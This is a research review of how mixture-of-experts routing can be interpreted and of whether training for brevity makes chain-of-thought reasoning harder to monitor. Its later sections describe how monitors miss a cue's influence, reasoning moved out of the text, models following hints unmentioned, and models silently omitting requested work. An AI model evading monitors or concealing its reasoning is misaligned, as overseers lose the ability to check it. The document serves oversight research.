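Early evidence on what experts specialise in was contradictory. In OLMoE, one expert in the first layer received nearly all tokens from scientific papers on arXiv, compared with the 12.5% it would get under even routing. In Mixtral, every expert received close to an even share of every kind of text, and its developers saw no obvious pattern by topic. Other researchers concluded that routing depends mainly on individual words or grammar. The two models may really differ, because Mixtral's experts probably began as copies of one dense network.

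Herbst and colleagues argue that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. They labelled every expert in 14 layers of three models, using the method described at the beginning, and most labels had F1 scores above 0.8. One OLMoE expert completes chemical names from fragments such as "-amine". Another promotes patent vocabulary, and a third completes abbreviations from role-playing games. An expert in Qwen3 responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

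One test of whether the labels predict behaviour used 30 OLMoE experts, with 20 sentences written for each from its label alone. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", the expert for such phrases should run at the second "the" and promote "room" as the next word. In most cases, the intended expert was among the eight largest contributors to the target word. 80% of the time, it didn't run at all on sentences written for other experts.

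The contrast between the two sets of sentences is good evidence that the labels describe something the experts do. Each figure on its own is weaker evidence than it looks, because OLMoE runs only eight of 64 experts per token. Any expert that runs and helps the target word is therefore likely to be in the top eight, and an expert that the router used evenly would be inactive on 87.5% of tokens whatever the sentence. The test also can't show what else an expert does, because every sentence came from the expert's label.

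Herbst and colleagues also grouped the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In late layers, the experts looked most specialised with 5,000 clusters, which the researchers take as evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad domains. However, splitting a cluster can raise this kind of score but never lower it, so finer clusters should give higher scores anyway. It is more informative that the gap between scores with fine and coarse clusters grows sharply in late layers. Even so, an expert could earn a high score by promoting several unrelated groups of words.

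### Bundles of unrelated features

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) starts from the argument that each expert has to handle many narrow topics, because text contains far more of them than a layer has experts. An expert's topics could be related, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery, or unrelated.

Researchers give two reasons to expect each expert to handle unrelated topics. Topics that rarely occur together interfere little when they share an expert, just as rare features can share a neuron. Balancing load within small batches also pushes the router to spread a single document across all the experts, which separates related topics and leaves each expert with pieces of many topics.

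To test this, they used sparse autoencoders to find which features of the model's activations drive each routing decision. For each feature, they estimated how much it raised an expert's score relative to the score needed for selection. They kept the 20 features that best distinguished each expert, had a language model describe them, and grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

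If an expert served one domain, its 20 features should all fall into one cluster. If they were a random selection from 50 clusters of equal size, they would occupy on average

$$50\left(1-\left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right)\approx 16.6$$

clusters. The experts averaged 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. One expert responded both to instructions for C compilers and to herbs and spices. Another responded to medical conditions and electronic components.

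This is strong evidence against experts specialising in a single domain, but it doesn't show that most experts lack a main theme. An expert with ten features about medicine and ten others about ten different subjects would also occupy 11 clusters. The comparison with chance is uncertain too, because random features would occupy fewer than 16.6 clusters if the clusters differ in size. Shuffling the features among the experts would give a better baseline.

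RouterInterp then turns the features into a description of each expert. For up to 45 features, it gives a language model some passages where the feature is active and the expert runs, and others where the feature is active but the expert doesn't run. A second language model then uses the description to predict which of 100 new passages activate the expert, and 15 of them do.

| Method | F1 on gpt-oss-20b | F1 on OLMoE |
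|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Labels made with Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The improvement from 0.30 to 0.49 overstates how much the features contribute, because the token list doesn't use a language model. A language model that described the expert from whole passages, without any features, scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b. RouterInterp's descriptions are better, but still unreliable. With one of the autoencoders for gpt-oss-20b, precision was 0.47, so more than half of the passages that seemed to fit a description didn't activate the expert.

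The features predict routing better than the descriptions do. Simple classifiers that used the features to predict which experts would run scored 0.73 on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.30 for classifiers that used only the current token. On OLMoE the scores were 0.74 and 0.56. The current token therefore explains a good deal of the routing in OLMoE but little in gpt-oss-20b. Much of the remaining difficulty may be in describing the router's choices in words people can use.

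### Routing follows the model's internal geometry

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, look for an explanation in the router's simple design. It multiplies a token's internal state $h$, which it reads from the residual stream, by a matrix $R$ to get one score per expert. For any two tokens,

$$\lVert Rh_1-Rh_2\rVert \le \lVert R\rVert\,\lVert h_1-h_2\rVert$$

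so tokens with similar states must get similar scores. The reverse isn't true, because the router ignores many differences between states. The researchers prove a tighter version of this limit and confirm the pattern in five models. Specialisation, they argue, comes from the way the model arranges its internal states and not from anything special about routing.

This would be true of any linear router, so it doesn't contradict the other accounts. If a model's states are grouped by topic, its routing can be too. Routing based on these states also explains why the same word can go to different experts. In gpt-oss-20b, "apple" activated mostly the same experts in the first layer whether the text was about daily life or code, but the overlap shrank in later layers, where the state depends more on context.

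The geometry may also explain the effect of small batches. Suppose that each state is $h_i=\mu+\xi_i$, where $\mu$ is common to every token in the batch and $\xi_i$ is specific to token $i$. The shared part raises the same experts' scores for every token, which makes the load uneven. In a simplified model, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove that a router can come close to minimising the balancing loss only if $R\mu$ is nearly the same for every expert, so that the shared part has almost no effect on which experts are chosen. In a batch of code, the shared part includes whatever marks the text as code, so the loss trains the router to ignore the information it would need to form code experts.

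The router suppressed the direction that tokens had in common in the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with a balancing loss, but not in Trinity-Mini, whose developers used biases instead. However, the two models also had different optimisers, and the tokens' states didn't become more alike with depth in Trinity-Mini, so its router had less to suppress.

Other results show how hard routing is to interpret. The researchers ran 60 models' solutions to 30 competition maths problems through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem by two different models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, about the same as solutions to different problems by one model. The way a solution was written evidently affected routing as much as the problem did. All the texts were about maths, though, so the result doesn't rule out experts that specialise in maths as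 a whole.

The last layers of gpt-oss-20b used the same experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers increased the loss on prompts by less than 10%. The increase was much larger once the text included an answer, so the other 20 experts mattered when the model was writing. A comparable model without reasoning training didn't rely on the same few experts across prompts in this way.

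### Which findings conflict?

Some of the disagreement about domains comes from using two different measures: the share of a domain's tokens that go to an expert, and the share of the expert's tokens that come from that domain. Suppose an expert receives 30% of Chinese tokens and 5% of all others, and a tenth of all tokens are Chinese. Of every 1,000 tokens, the expert processes 30 Chinese ones and 45 others. A Chinese token is six times as likely as any other token to go to this expert, but 60% of the tokens the expert processes are not Chinese.

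The results for OLMoE's arXiv expert and those of Qiu and colleagues are based on the share of a domain's tokens that go to an expert, so they are compatible with Lasy and colleagues' finding that an expert has many unrelated roles. Falke and colleagues' purity score is based on the share of an expert's tokens that come from a domain, but they calculated it on data with only eight very distinct domains.

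The disagreement between Herbst and colleagues and Lasy and colleagues is more serious, because both studied OLMoE. Part of it comes from differences in how they tested their labels. Herbst and colleagues wrote and tested their labels on the passages where an expert contributed most, and the expert was active in half of the test passages. Always answering "yes" would score 0.67 on that test but 0.26 on the RouterInterp test, which also uses a stricter definition of a match. The labels' scores, above 0.8 on the first test and 0.31 on the second, therefore can't be compared directly.

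But Herbst and colleagues also conclude that an expert is a coherent unit that a short label can capture, and this does conflict with RouterInterp. When Lasy and colleagues tried this kind of label on ordinary passages that activate an expert, 19% of the OLMoE labels scored zero because they were too narrow. Most likely, many labels correctly describe an expert's strongest role but miss most of its others.

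It is also unclear how much of the mixing comes from load balancing. Qiu and colleagues showed that small-batch balancing spreads domains over the experts, and Lasy and colleagues propose that it also bundles unrelated topics together. One could test this proposal by applying RouterInterp to two models that differ only in the number of sequences used for balancing. If it is right, the experts in the model balanced over more sequences should occupy fewer clusters.

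### Does cosine routing make experts easier to inspect?

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, changed the router so that tokens and experts have positions in the same 64-dimensional space. In each layer, the router selects the four of 1,024 experts whose directions are closest to the token's. Each expert is like a single neuron, in that it reads one direction of the residual stream and writes to one direction.

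The researchers listed the ten words that an expert's output promotes most to find out what the expert does. One expert promotes "before", "after" and "prior", and another promotes European capitals. They judged about 15% of the experts to have a clear single meaning and 65% to be moderately polysemantic. They nevertheless call the experts monosemantic by construction, because each reads and writes only one direction. That doesn't follow, since a neuron also reads one direction and can respond to many unrelated things.

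The interventions are more convincing. Moving tokens' positions towards the expert for time words increased the probability of such words in 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321%. Blocking one geographic expert reduced the probability of place names by 23%. Blocking the chosen experts for numbers and for connecting words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, apparently because the router rarely selected those experts on the test prompts.

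An ordinary linear router allowed similar control, so Ternovtsii and Bilak claim only that cosine routing makes experts easier to find, because an auditor can inspect their positions without running text through the model. But the word lists come from the experts' outputs, and one could make them for any router. The experts are probably readable more because they are small than because the router uses cosine. The models had at most 84 million parameters and were trained only on Wikipedia text, and the researchers don't claim that the results extend to experts of normal size.

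### What can an auditor learn from routing alone?

Routing reliably shows which experts did not process a token. In gpt-oss-20b, 28 of the 32 experts in each layer contribute nothing at a given token's position. An auditor looking for the cause of a particular output can ignore those experts at that position, but has to check earlier positions too, because attention can carry forward the results of experts that were active there.

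The expert choices also contain a lot of information about the text. Choosing four experts out of 32 allows 35,960 combinations in a single layer, and Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite security research in which expert choices leaked information about users' queries. But auditors can usually read the text itself. They want to know how the model processes it, which a combination of experts doesn't explain even if it identifies the sentence.

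When researchers shuffled or reversed the words of ordinary web text, routers became less confident in their choices. Unusual routing could therefore help to flag garbled input, but a harmful request in fluent English might well produce normal routing.

Comparing routing across many examples can show where to look for a behaviour. Lasy and colleagues cite work in which switching off a small set of experts reliably turned a model's refusals of unsafe requests on or off. The evidence that those experts mattered came from switching them off, not from the routing record. To find such experts, an auditor should record routing throughout the answer, because in the experiments with paired questions, routing on the prompt didn't predict which experts the model used in its reply.

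Treating an inactive expert as proof that a topic is absent would be a dangerous mistake. Suppose an auditor labels one expert "medicine" because it activates most strongly on medical text. Other experts may also handle medical features alongside unrelated ones, so the model could be reasoning about a patient while the "medicine" expert is inactive.

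## Does training for shorter reasoning make it harder to check?

To interpret an expert, an auditor has to put a model's internal activity into words. A chain of thought is already in words, so an auditor can try to check the model's reasoning by reading it, without special tools. But the model runs its layers again for every token it writes, so developers can save money by training it with a length penalty, an efficiency pressure that rewards brevity.

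### Why written reasoning can be evidence

A transformer with 36 layers can run a calculation through at most 36 layers in sequence before it has to choose the next token. Attention can bring in results from earlier positions, but a layer can use only what the layers below it computed there, so looking back doesn't make the sequence longer. To continue the calculation, the model has to write a token and read it back in at the first layer. A model with $L$ layers that writes $T$ tokens can therefore run a calculation through about $L\times T$ layers in sequence, or 18,000 for 36 layers and 500 tokens.

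Only the chosen token passes from the last layer back to the first. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each token carries at most $\log_2 150{,}000$, or about 17 bits. A calculation with too many dependent steps for one pass therefore has to leave traces in the text. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites Li and colleagues (2024) on such "inherently serial" problems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the chance to monitor this text as new and fragile.

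Suppose a problem takes 100 steps, each depending on the one before, and one token is enough to record a result. A model that can do four steps before each token has to write at least 24 intermediate results before the answer. A model that can do 20 steps has to write only four. In practice, models write far more than the minimum, because they restate the question, check their work and try approaches that fail. A length penalty pushes a model towards its minimum, which falls as the model becomes able to do more steps before each token.

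This argument covers only the steps a model needs to write down. If a user hints that the answer is C, the hint can change the model's answer within a single pass, without the model writing anything about it. Whether the reasoning mentions the hint depends on habits the model learned in training. A sentence about the hint might add 20 tokens without improving accuracy, so a length penalty might remove it.

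### Three ways to reward brevity

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested this on three open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B. They trained the models on 2,223 mathematics competition questions using reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to each question, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

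In the formulas below, $|y|$ is the length of response $y$ in tokens, and $c(y)$ is 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. The first method, a hard budget, cuts every response off at $B$ tokens and scores whatever is left:

$$r = c(\text{first } B \text{ tokens of } y)$$

Another method gives the model a target. It adds "Think for $b$ tokens" to each problem, with a randomly chosen $b$, and penalises any difference from that length:

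$$r = c(y)-\alpha\,\bigl|\,b-|y|\,\bigr|$$

The third method rewards a response for being shorter than the model's other responses to the same problem, whose lengths range from $n_{\min}$ to $n_{\max}$:

$$r = c(y)+\beta\,\ell, \qquad \lambda = 0.5-\frac{|y|-n_{\min}}{n_{\max}-n_{\min}}$$

Here $\ell=\lambda$ for a correct response. For a wrong one, $\ell$ is the smaller of $\lambda$ and 0, so a wrong response never earns a reward for being short.

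The table shows how the methods would score four responses, with a budget and a target of 1,000 tokens, $\alpha=0.0005$ and $\beta=1$.

| Response | Hard budget | Target | Group reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens, wrong | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 600 tokens, right | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 tokens, right | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1,200 tokens, right if it can finish | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The hard budget gives no incentive to shorten responses that already fit within it. The group reward always favours the shortest correct response, while the target method penalises responses that are too short as well as those that are too long. None of the three rewards depends on the content of the reasoning.

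Lewis-Lim and colleagues ran each model trained with length targets at 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. This brought the number of settings to five for each of the three original models, or 15 in total.

### Does the reasoning help to predict the model?

They measured faithfulness by whether the reasoning helps someone predict what the model will do next. Three other language models saw a question and the trained model's answer, and had to predict its answer to a similar question. For example, they might see a patient's record with the model's judgement on whether the patient has diabetes, then a record that differs only in genetic risk. They made each prediction once without the model's reasoning on the first question and once with it. If $a_{\text{no}}$ and $a_{\text{cot}}$ are the shares of correct predictions, then

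$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{a_{\text{cot}}-a_{\text{no}}}{1-a_{\text{no}}}$$

For the original Qwen3-8B, the reasoning raised accuracy from 68.3% to 77.8%, or 9.5 points out of a possible 31.7, so the score is about 30%. The table gives the scores in percent, averaged over seven prediction and decision tasks.

| Model | Before training | Hard budget | Group reward | Target of 512 | Target of 1,000 | Target of 3,000 |
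|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.8 | 29.6 | 33.1 | 30.6 | 26.4 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.7 | 29.0 | 23.0 | 24.6 | 24.3 | 26.4 |
| Olmo3-7B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 20.3 |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but shorter reasoning doesn't seem to be the main reason. The group reward made Qwen3-8B's reasoning 65% shorter and slightly raised its faithfulness score. With the target method, the same model scored higher at 512 tokens than at 3,000.

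The models' inconsistency explains more of the loss in faithfulness than the length of their reasoning does. If a model answers "yes" to a question on 60% of tries, nobody can predict a single answer with more than 60% accuracy, however good the explanation. Lewis-Lim and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and measured how many matched the most common one. Changes in this consistency correlated with changes in faithfulness at 0.87, compared with 0.46 for changes in length. Some of that correlation is built into the measure, because inconsistency lowers the highest score any explanation could reach. The researchers estimate that this lower limit accounts for more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 settings. For Qwen3-4B with the two shorter targets, it accounts for only about a quarter, so the text itself probably became less informative there.

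The diabetes task shows how inconsistency affects an auditor. The original Olmo3-7B answered "yes" for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and "no" for 99% of the others, and it gave glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After training, with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered "yes" in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic ones and a quarter for normal ones. In its reasoning, it still described prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. Its faithfulness score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%, because an auditor who believed the explanation could no longer use it to predict the next answer.

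Training also helped on some tasks. Qwen3-4B became more consistent at predicting the results of a bank's marketing calls, and its faithfulness on that task rose by about 20 points with the target method.

The reasoning was least useful when the second question led the model to change its answer. Even before training, reading it made predictions 2 to 3 points less accurate in these cases, and in 10 of the 15 settings training took away another 3 to 8 points. In one pair of diabetes records, the original Olmo3-7B considered a patient's low genetic risk but set it aside and based its answer on glucose. When the risk was medium instead, it changed its answer from "no" to "yes". All three predictors predicted the new answer correctly without the reasoning but not with it. Auditors often read reasoning to find out what would change a decision, so these cases matter more than their effect on the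 average suggests.

The length rewards may not have caused all of this. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared the trained models with the original ones, not with models given the same mathematics training without a length reward. Training on competition problems could by itself make a model less consistent on medical records.

### Does the reasoning reveal an outside influence?

Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured monitorability by adding a cue to the question. They then checked whether a monitor, another language model that saw only the reasoning, could detect that the cue had changed the answer.

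Nobody can tell whether the cue caused any particular answer, because the model might have given that answer anyway. But suppose the model chooses option D 20% of the time without the cue and 50% of the time with it. The cue is then responsible for at least 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of the D answers. If the monitor flags 45% of them, its adjusted detection rate is 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. The score multiplies this rate, capped at 1, by a term for false alarms:

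$$\text{score}=\text{adjusted detection rate}\times\sqrt{t_0\,t_1}$$

Here $t_0$ is the share of responses without the cue that the monitor correctly doesn't flag, and $t_1$ is the same share for responses where the cue was present but the model didn't follow it. With $t_0=0.95$ and $t_1=0.9$, the score is about 0.69. The adjusted rate depends on how many D answers the monitor flags, not which ones, so flagging the wrong responses can raise it.

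One set of cues tested for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model had to help a user with a decision or question, such as whether clean-energy tax credits are sound policy, and the cue revealed the user's views, either directly or through emails or browsing history from which the model had to infer them. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. The shortest chains of thought still began by summarising the user's profile and relating the answer to it.

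The other cues recommended a wrong answer to a medical question, for instance by claiming that most colleagues believed it. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less, but with the 512-token target all three lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The evidence disappeared in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue. The monitor judged that the model had ignored the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B kept mentioning the cue, but the share of responses that treated it as agreement with the model's own clinical argument rose from 11% to 37%. An auditor who searched the text for any mention of colleagues would catch the second kind of response but not the first.

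The number of tokens doesn't explain these losses well. With the 512-token target, Olmo3-7B wrote more tokens than Qwen3-8B did after training with the hard budget, but it scored 0.49 while Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. The loss correlated more strongly (0.68) with how much training shortened a model's reasoning relative to its original length. All the largest losses came from the 512-token target, so the instruction to think for so few tokens could also have contributed.

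A model's behaviour can change even when its monitorability score is stable. The group reward raised the effect of one medical cue on Olmo3-7B's answers from 25 to 39 percentage points. The monitor might recognise the cue's influence at the same rate as before, but there would be more of it to detect. Sycophancy, by contrast, didn't increase noticeably in any setting.

### Why other experiments disagree

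Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe two earlier studies of length penalties that reached different results. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that penalizing the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability, although their models learned to reason in Chinese. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a simple word counter may have counted very few. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this in toy tasks.

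Another experiment found that a length penalty made models mention an influence more often. It trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics with the reward

$$r=c(y)\,\bigl(1-\alpha\,s(z)\bigr), \qquad s(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which a response is longer than the average correct response to the same problem. With $\alpha=0.4$, a correct response of average length earns 0.8, and one that is two standard deviations shorter earns about 0.95. Models trained in the same way with $\alpha=0$ served as a control, which the experiment of Lewis-Lim and colleagues lacked.

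The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a Stanford professor's opinion. Among the answers that switched to the hinted option, they measured the share whose reasoning gave the hint as a reason. This share rose with the strength of the penalty and roughly in proportion to how much the reasoning had shrunk. The original model was more likely to give the hint as a reason at some reasoning lengths than at others, but the change in length explained only about 41% of the increase at the strongest penalty. The researchers found no convincing explanation for the rest.

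An earlier study found that length penalties reduce faithfulness, but it measured faithfulness by searching the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". Suppose a model writes that the professor favours C but that it should think for itself, and then chooses C. The keyword search counts this as a mention of the hint, while the newer test counts it as unfaithful. Under the newer definition, the faithfulness of the earlier study's own models rose with the penalty. Text that passes either test could alert an auditor, so the better definition depends on whether the auditor wants a warning or an explanation.

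The increase doesn't cancel out the losses on medical cues. The hint test included only answers that followed the hint and didn't measure false alarms. Its cues and rewards also differed from those of Lewis-Lim and colleagues. In both cases, though, training for brevity usually left evidence of an outside influence in place, at least until the reasoning became very short.

The same researchers also found that models trained with the length penalty took more shortcuts. When counting spelling mistakes in a long text, the original Qwen3-4B checked word by word and was right 94% of the time. The trained model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its wrong answers it had checked whole paragraphs at once. An auditor could see that shortcut in the reasoning. But when rewriting code, the trained model often left out functions that it should have copied unchanged, and a language model reading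 its reasoning couldn't detect the omissions. A monitor for outside influences wouldn't catch them either, because the model did less work than the user asked for.

### Is longer reasoning easier to monitor?

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared models at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that changes how long a model thinks, and found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which presents the work, adds that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

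Users change the effort setting after training, whereas a length penalty changes how the model usually reasons, so this result doesn't show that a penalty makes reasoning harder to monitor. The models that Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained to follow a length target are a closer test, because the same trained model can reason at several lengths. On the medical cues, Qwen3-4B lost little monitorability with a target of 3,000 tokens and more with shorter targets. On sycophancy, even the shortest reasoning was enough for monitoring. A single sentence can reveal that a model is following a user's opinion, so reasoning beyond that sentence adds little.

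### Can training bring the evidence back?

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a further stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning $C$ reduces uncertainty about the output $Y$:

$$I(C;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid C)$$

If "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. If the reasoning makes one of them 90% likely, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning provides 0.53 bits. Computing the reward requires no human labels or monitor. Avoiding a monitor matters because a model trained against one may learn to satisfy it instead of becoming easier to understand.

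The team tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one of them because earlier training had compressed it. Monitorability improved in all three. In models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded, the extra training made unsafe responses easier to predict from the chain of thought and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

These results suggest that the damage from compression is at least partly reversible. But reasoning can reveal an answer without explaining it. Someone who reads "I will choose C" knows what the model will choose but not why. The improvement on separate monitoring tests is therefore better evidence of recovery than a higher reward. The method is useful to developers only if the repaired reasoning stays shorter than the original, since otherwise the saving from the length penalty is lost.

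### Moving reasoning out of the text

A developer can also save tokens by letting the model do more work between them. A looped model runs the same layers several times before it chooses a token. With 36 layers and four loops, a calculation can pass through 144 layers before the model writes anything, without the model storing any more weights. Each extra loop adds computation per token, so looping saves money only if the model needs enough fewer tokens to offset it.

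When a model reasons in continuous states, it feeds its final list of numbers back in at each intermediate step instead of turning it into a token. A list of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, compared with about 17 for a token. The model can therefore pass on far more information at each step, but none of it is in words. An auditor would have to interpret the lists with probes or sparse autoencoders, which brings back the problems of overlapping features and mixed neurons.

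The two designs weaken the argument for written reasoning to different degrees. A looped model still has to write something if a problem takes more steps than its loops allow, whereas a model that reasons in continuous states can take as many steps as the developer permits without writing anything.

### Abler models need to write less

Models can also come to need less written reasoning without being penalized for its length. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their base model (the model before reinforcement learning) has lower perplexity. Some architecture changes also improved this ability. OpenAI calls it an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but still expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

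One possible reason for the link with perplexity is that ordinary text often leaves out the working. If a page reads "17, 26 and 38 add up to 81", a model can predict "81" reliably only by doing the sum internally. Training a base model to predict text better therefore also rewards it for doing more steps in one pass. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence for the same link and argues that all leading developers should publish how their base models' perplexity relates to what the models can do without writing out their reasoning.

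Researchers can measure how well models solve tasks without writing out their reasoning by comparing them with people. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 benchmarks to estimate how long people typically take on tasks that a model gets right half the time without written reasoning.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's testers at AISI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. For the models tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes. A Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), points out that both times are estimates of difficulty. They don't measure the number of steps in the model's calculation, because a model may recognise a method that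 a student would have to work out.

The tests measure what GPT-6 Astra can do without writing anything, so they don't show what it leaves out when it is free to write. But the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that monitoring its chain of thought is also substantially less effective than it was for the earlier model Sol. According to the commentary, OpenAI attributes the decline to greater ability, not to recurrent depth (looping) or direct pressure on the chain of thought. The commentary objects that OpenAI did not consider changes in the pretraining data. Draganover argues that looping can add to the effect of lower perplexity. These explanations are hard to separate in a single model that differs from its predecessor in several ways.

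### Separating the penalty from the ability

Greater ability and a length penalty could together make reasoning harder to check than either does alone. Suppose both models in the 100-step example write 60 intermediate results by default, and a strong penalty cuts each model to the fewest it needs.

| Steps the model can do before each token | Results written without a penalty | Results written with a strong penalty |
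|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 24 |
| 20 | 60 | 4 |

In this example, greater capability alone removes nothing from the text, and the penalty removes 36 results from the weaker model's text but 56 from the more capable model's. Real models won't match these numbers, and a more capable model may well write less even without a penalty. But the example shows why an experiment on weak models could underestimate the risk.

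The models that Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained have at most 8 billion parameters and probably can't do much reasoning without writing it out. Their finding that monitorability mostly survives training for shorter reasoning may therefore not hold for a model like GPT-6 Astra. They also didn't test long tasks in which a model acts on its own, because even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete such tasks reliably enough.

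A developer with a more capable model could settle much of this by training two copies that differ only in the length penalty. Testers would sort problems by whether the model can solve them without writing out its reasoning, then compare how well a monitor does on the two copies within each group. If the penalty reduces monitorability only on problems the model can solve without writing, auditors could still rely on the written reasoning for the hardest tasks. As models improve, fewer tasks would require written reasoning.
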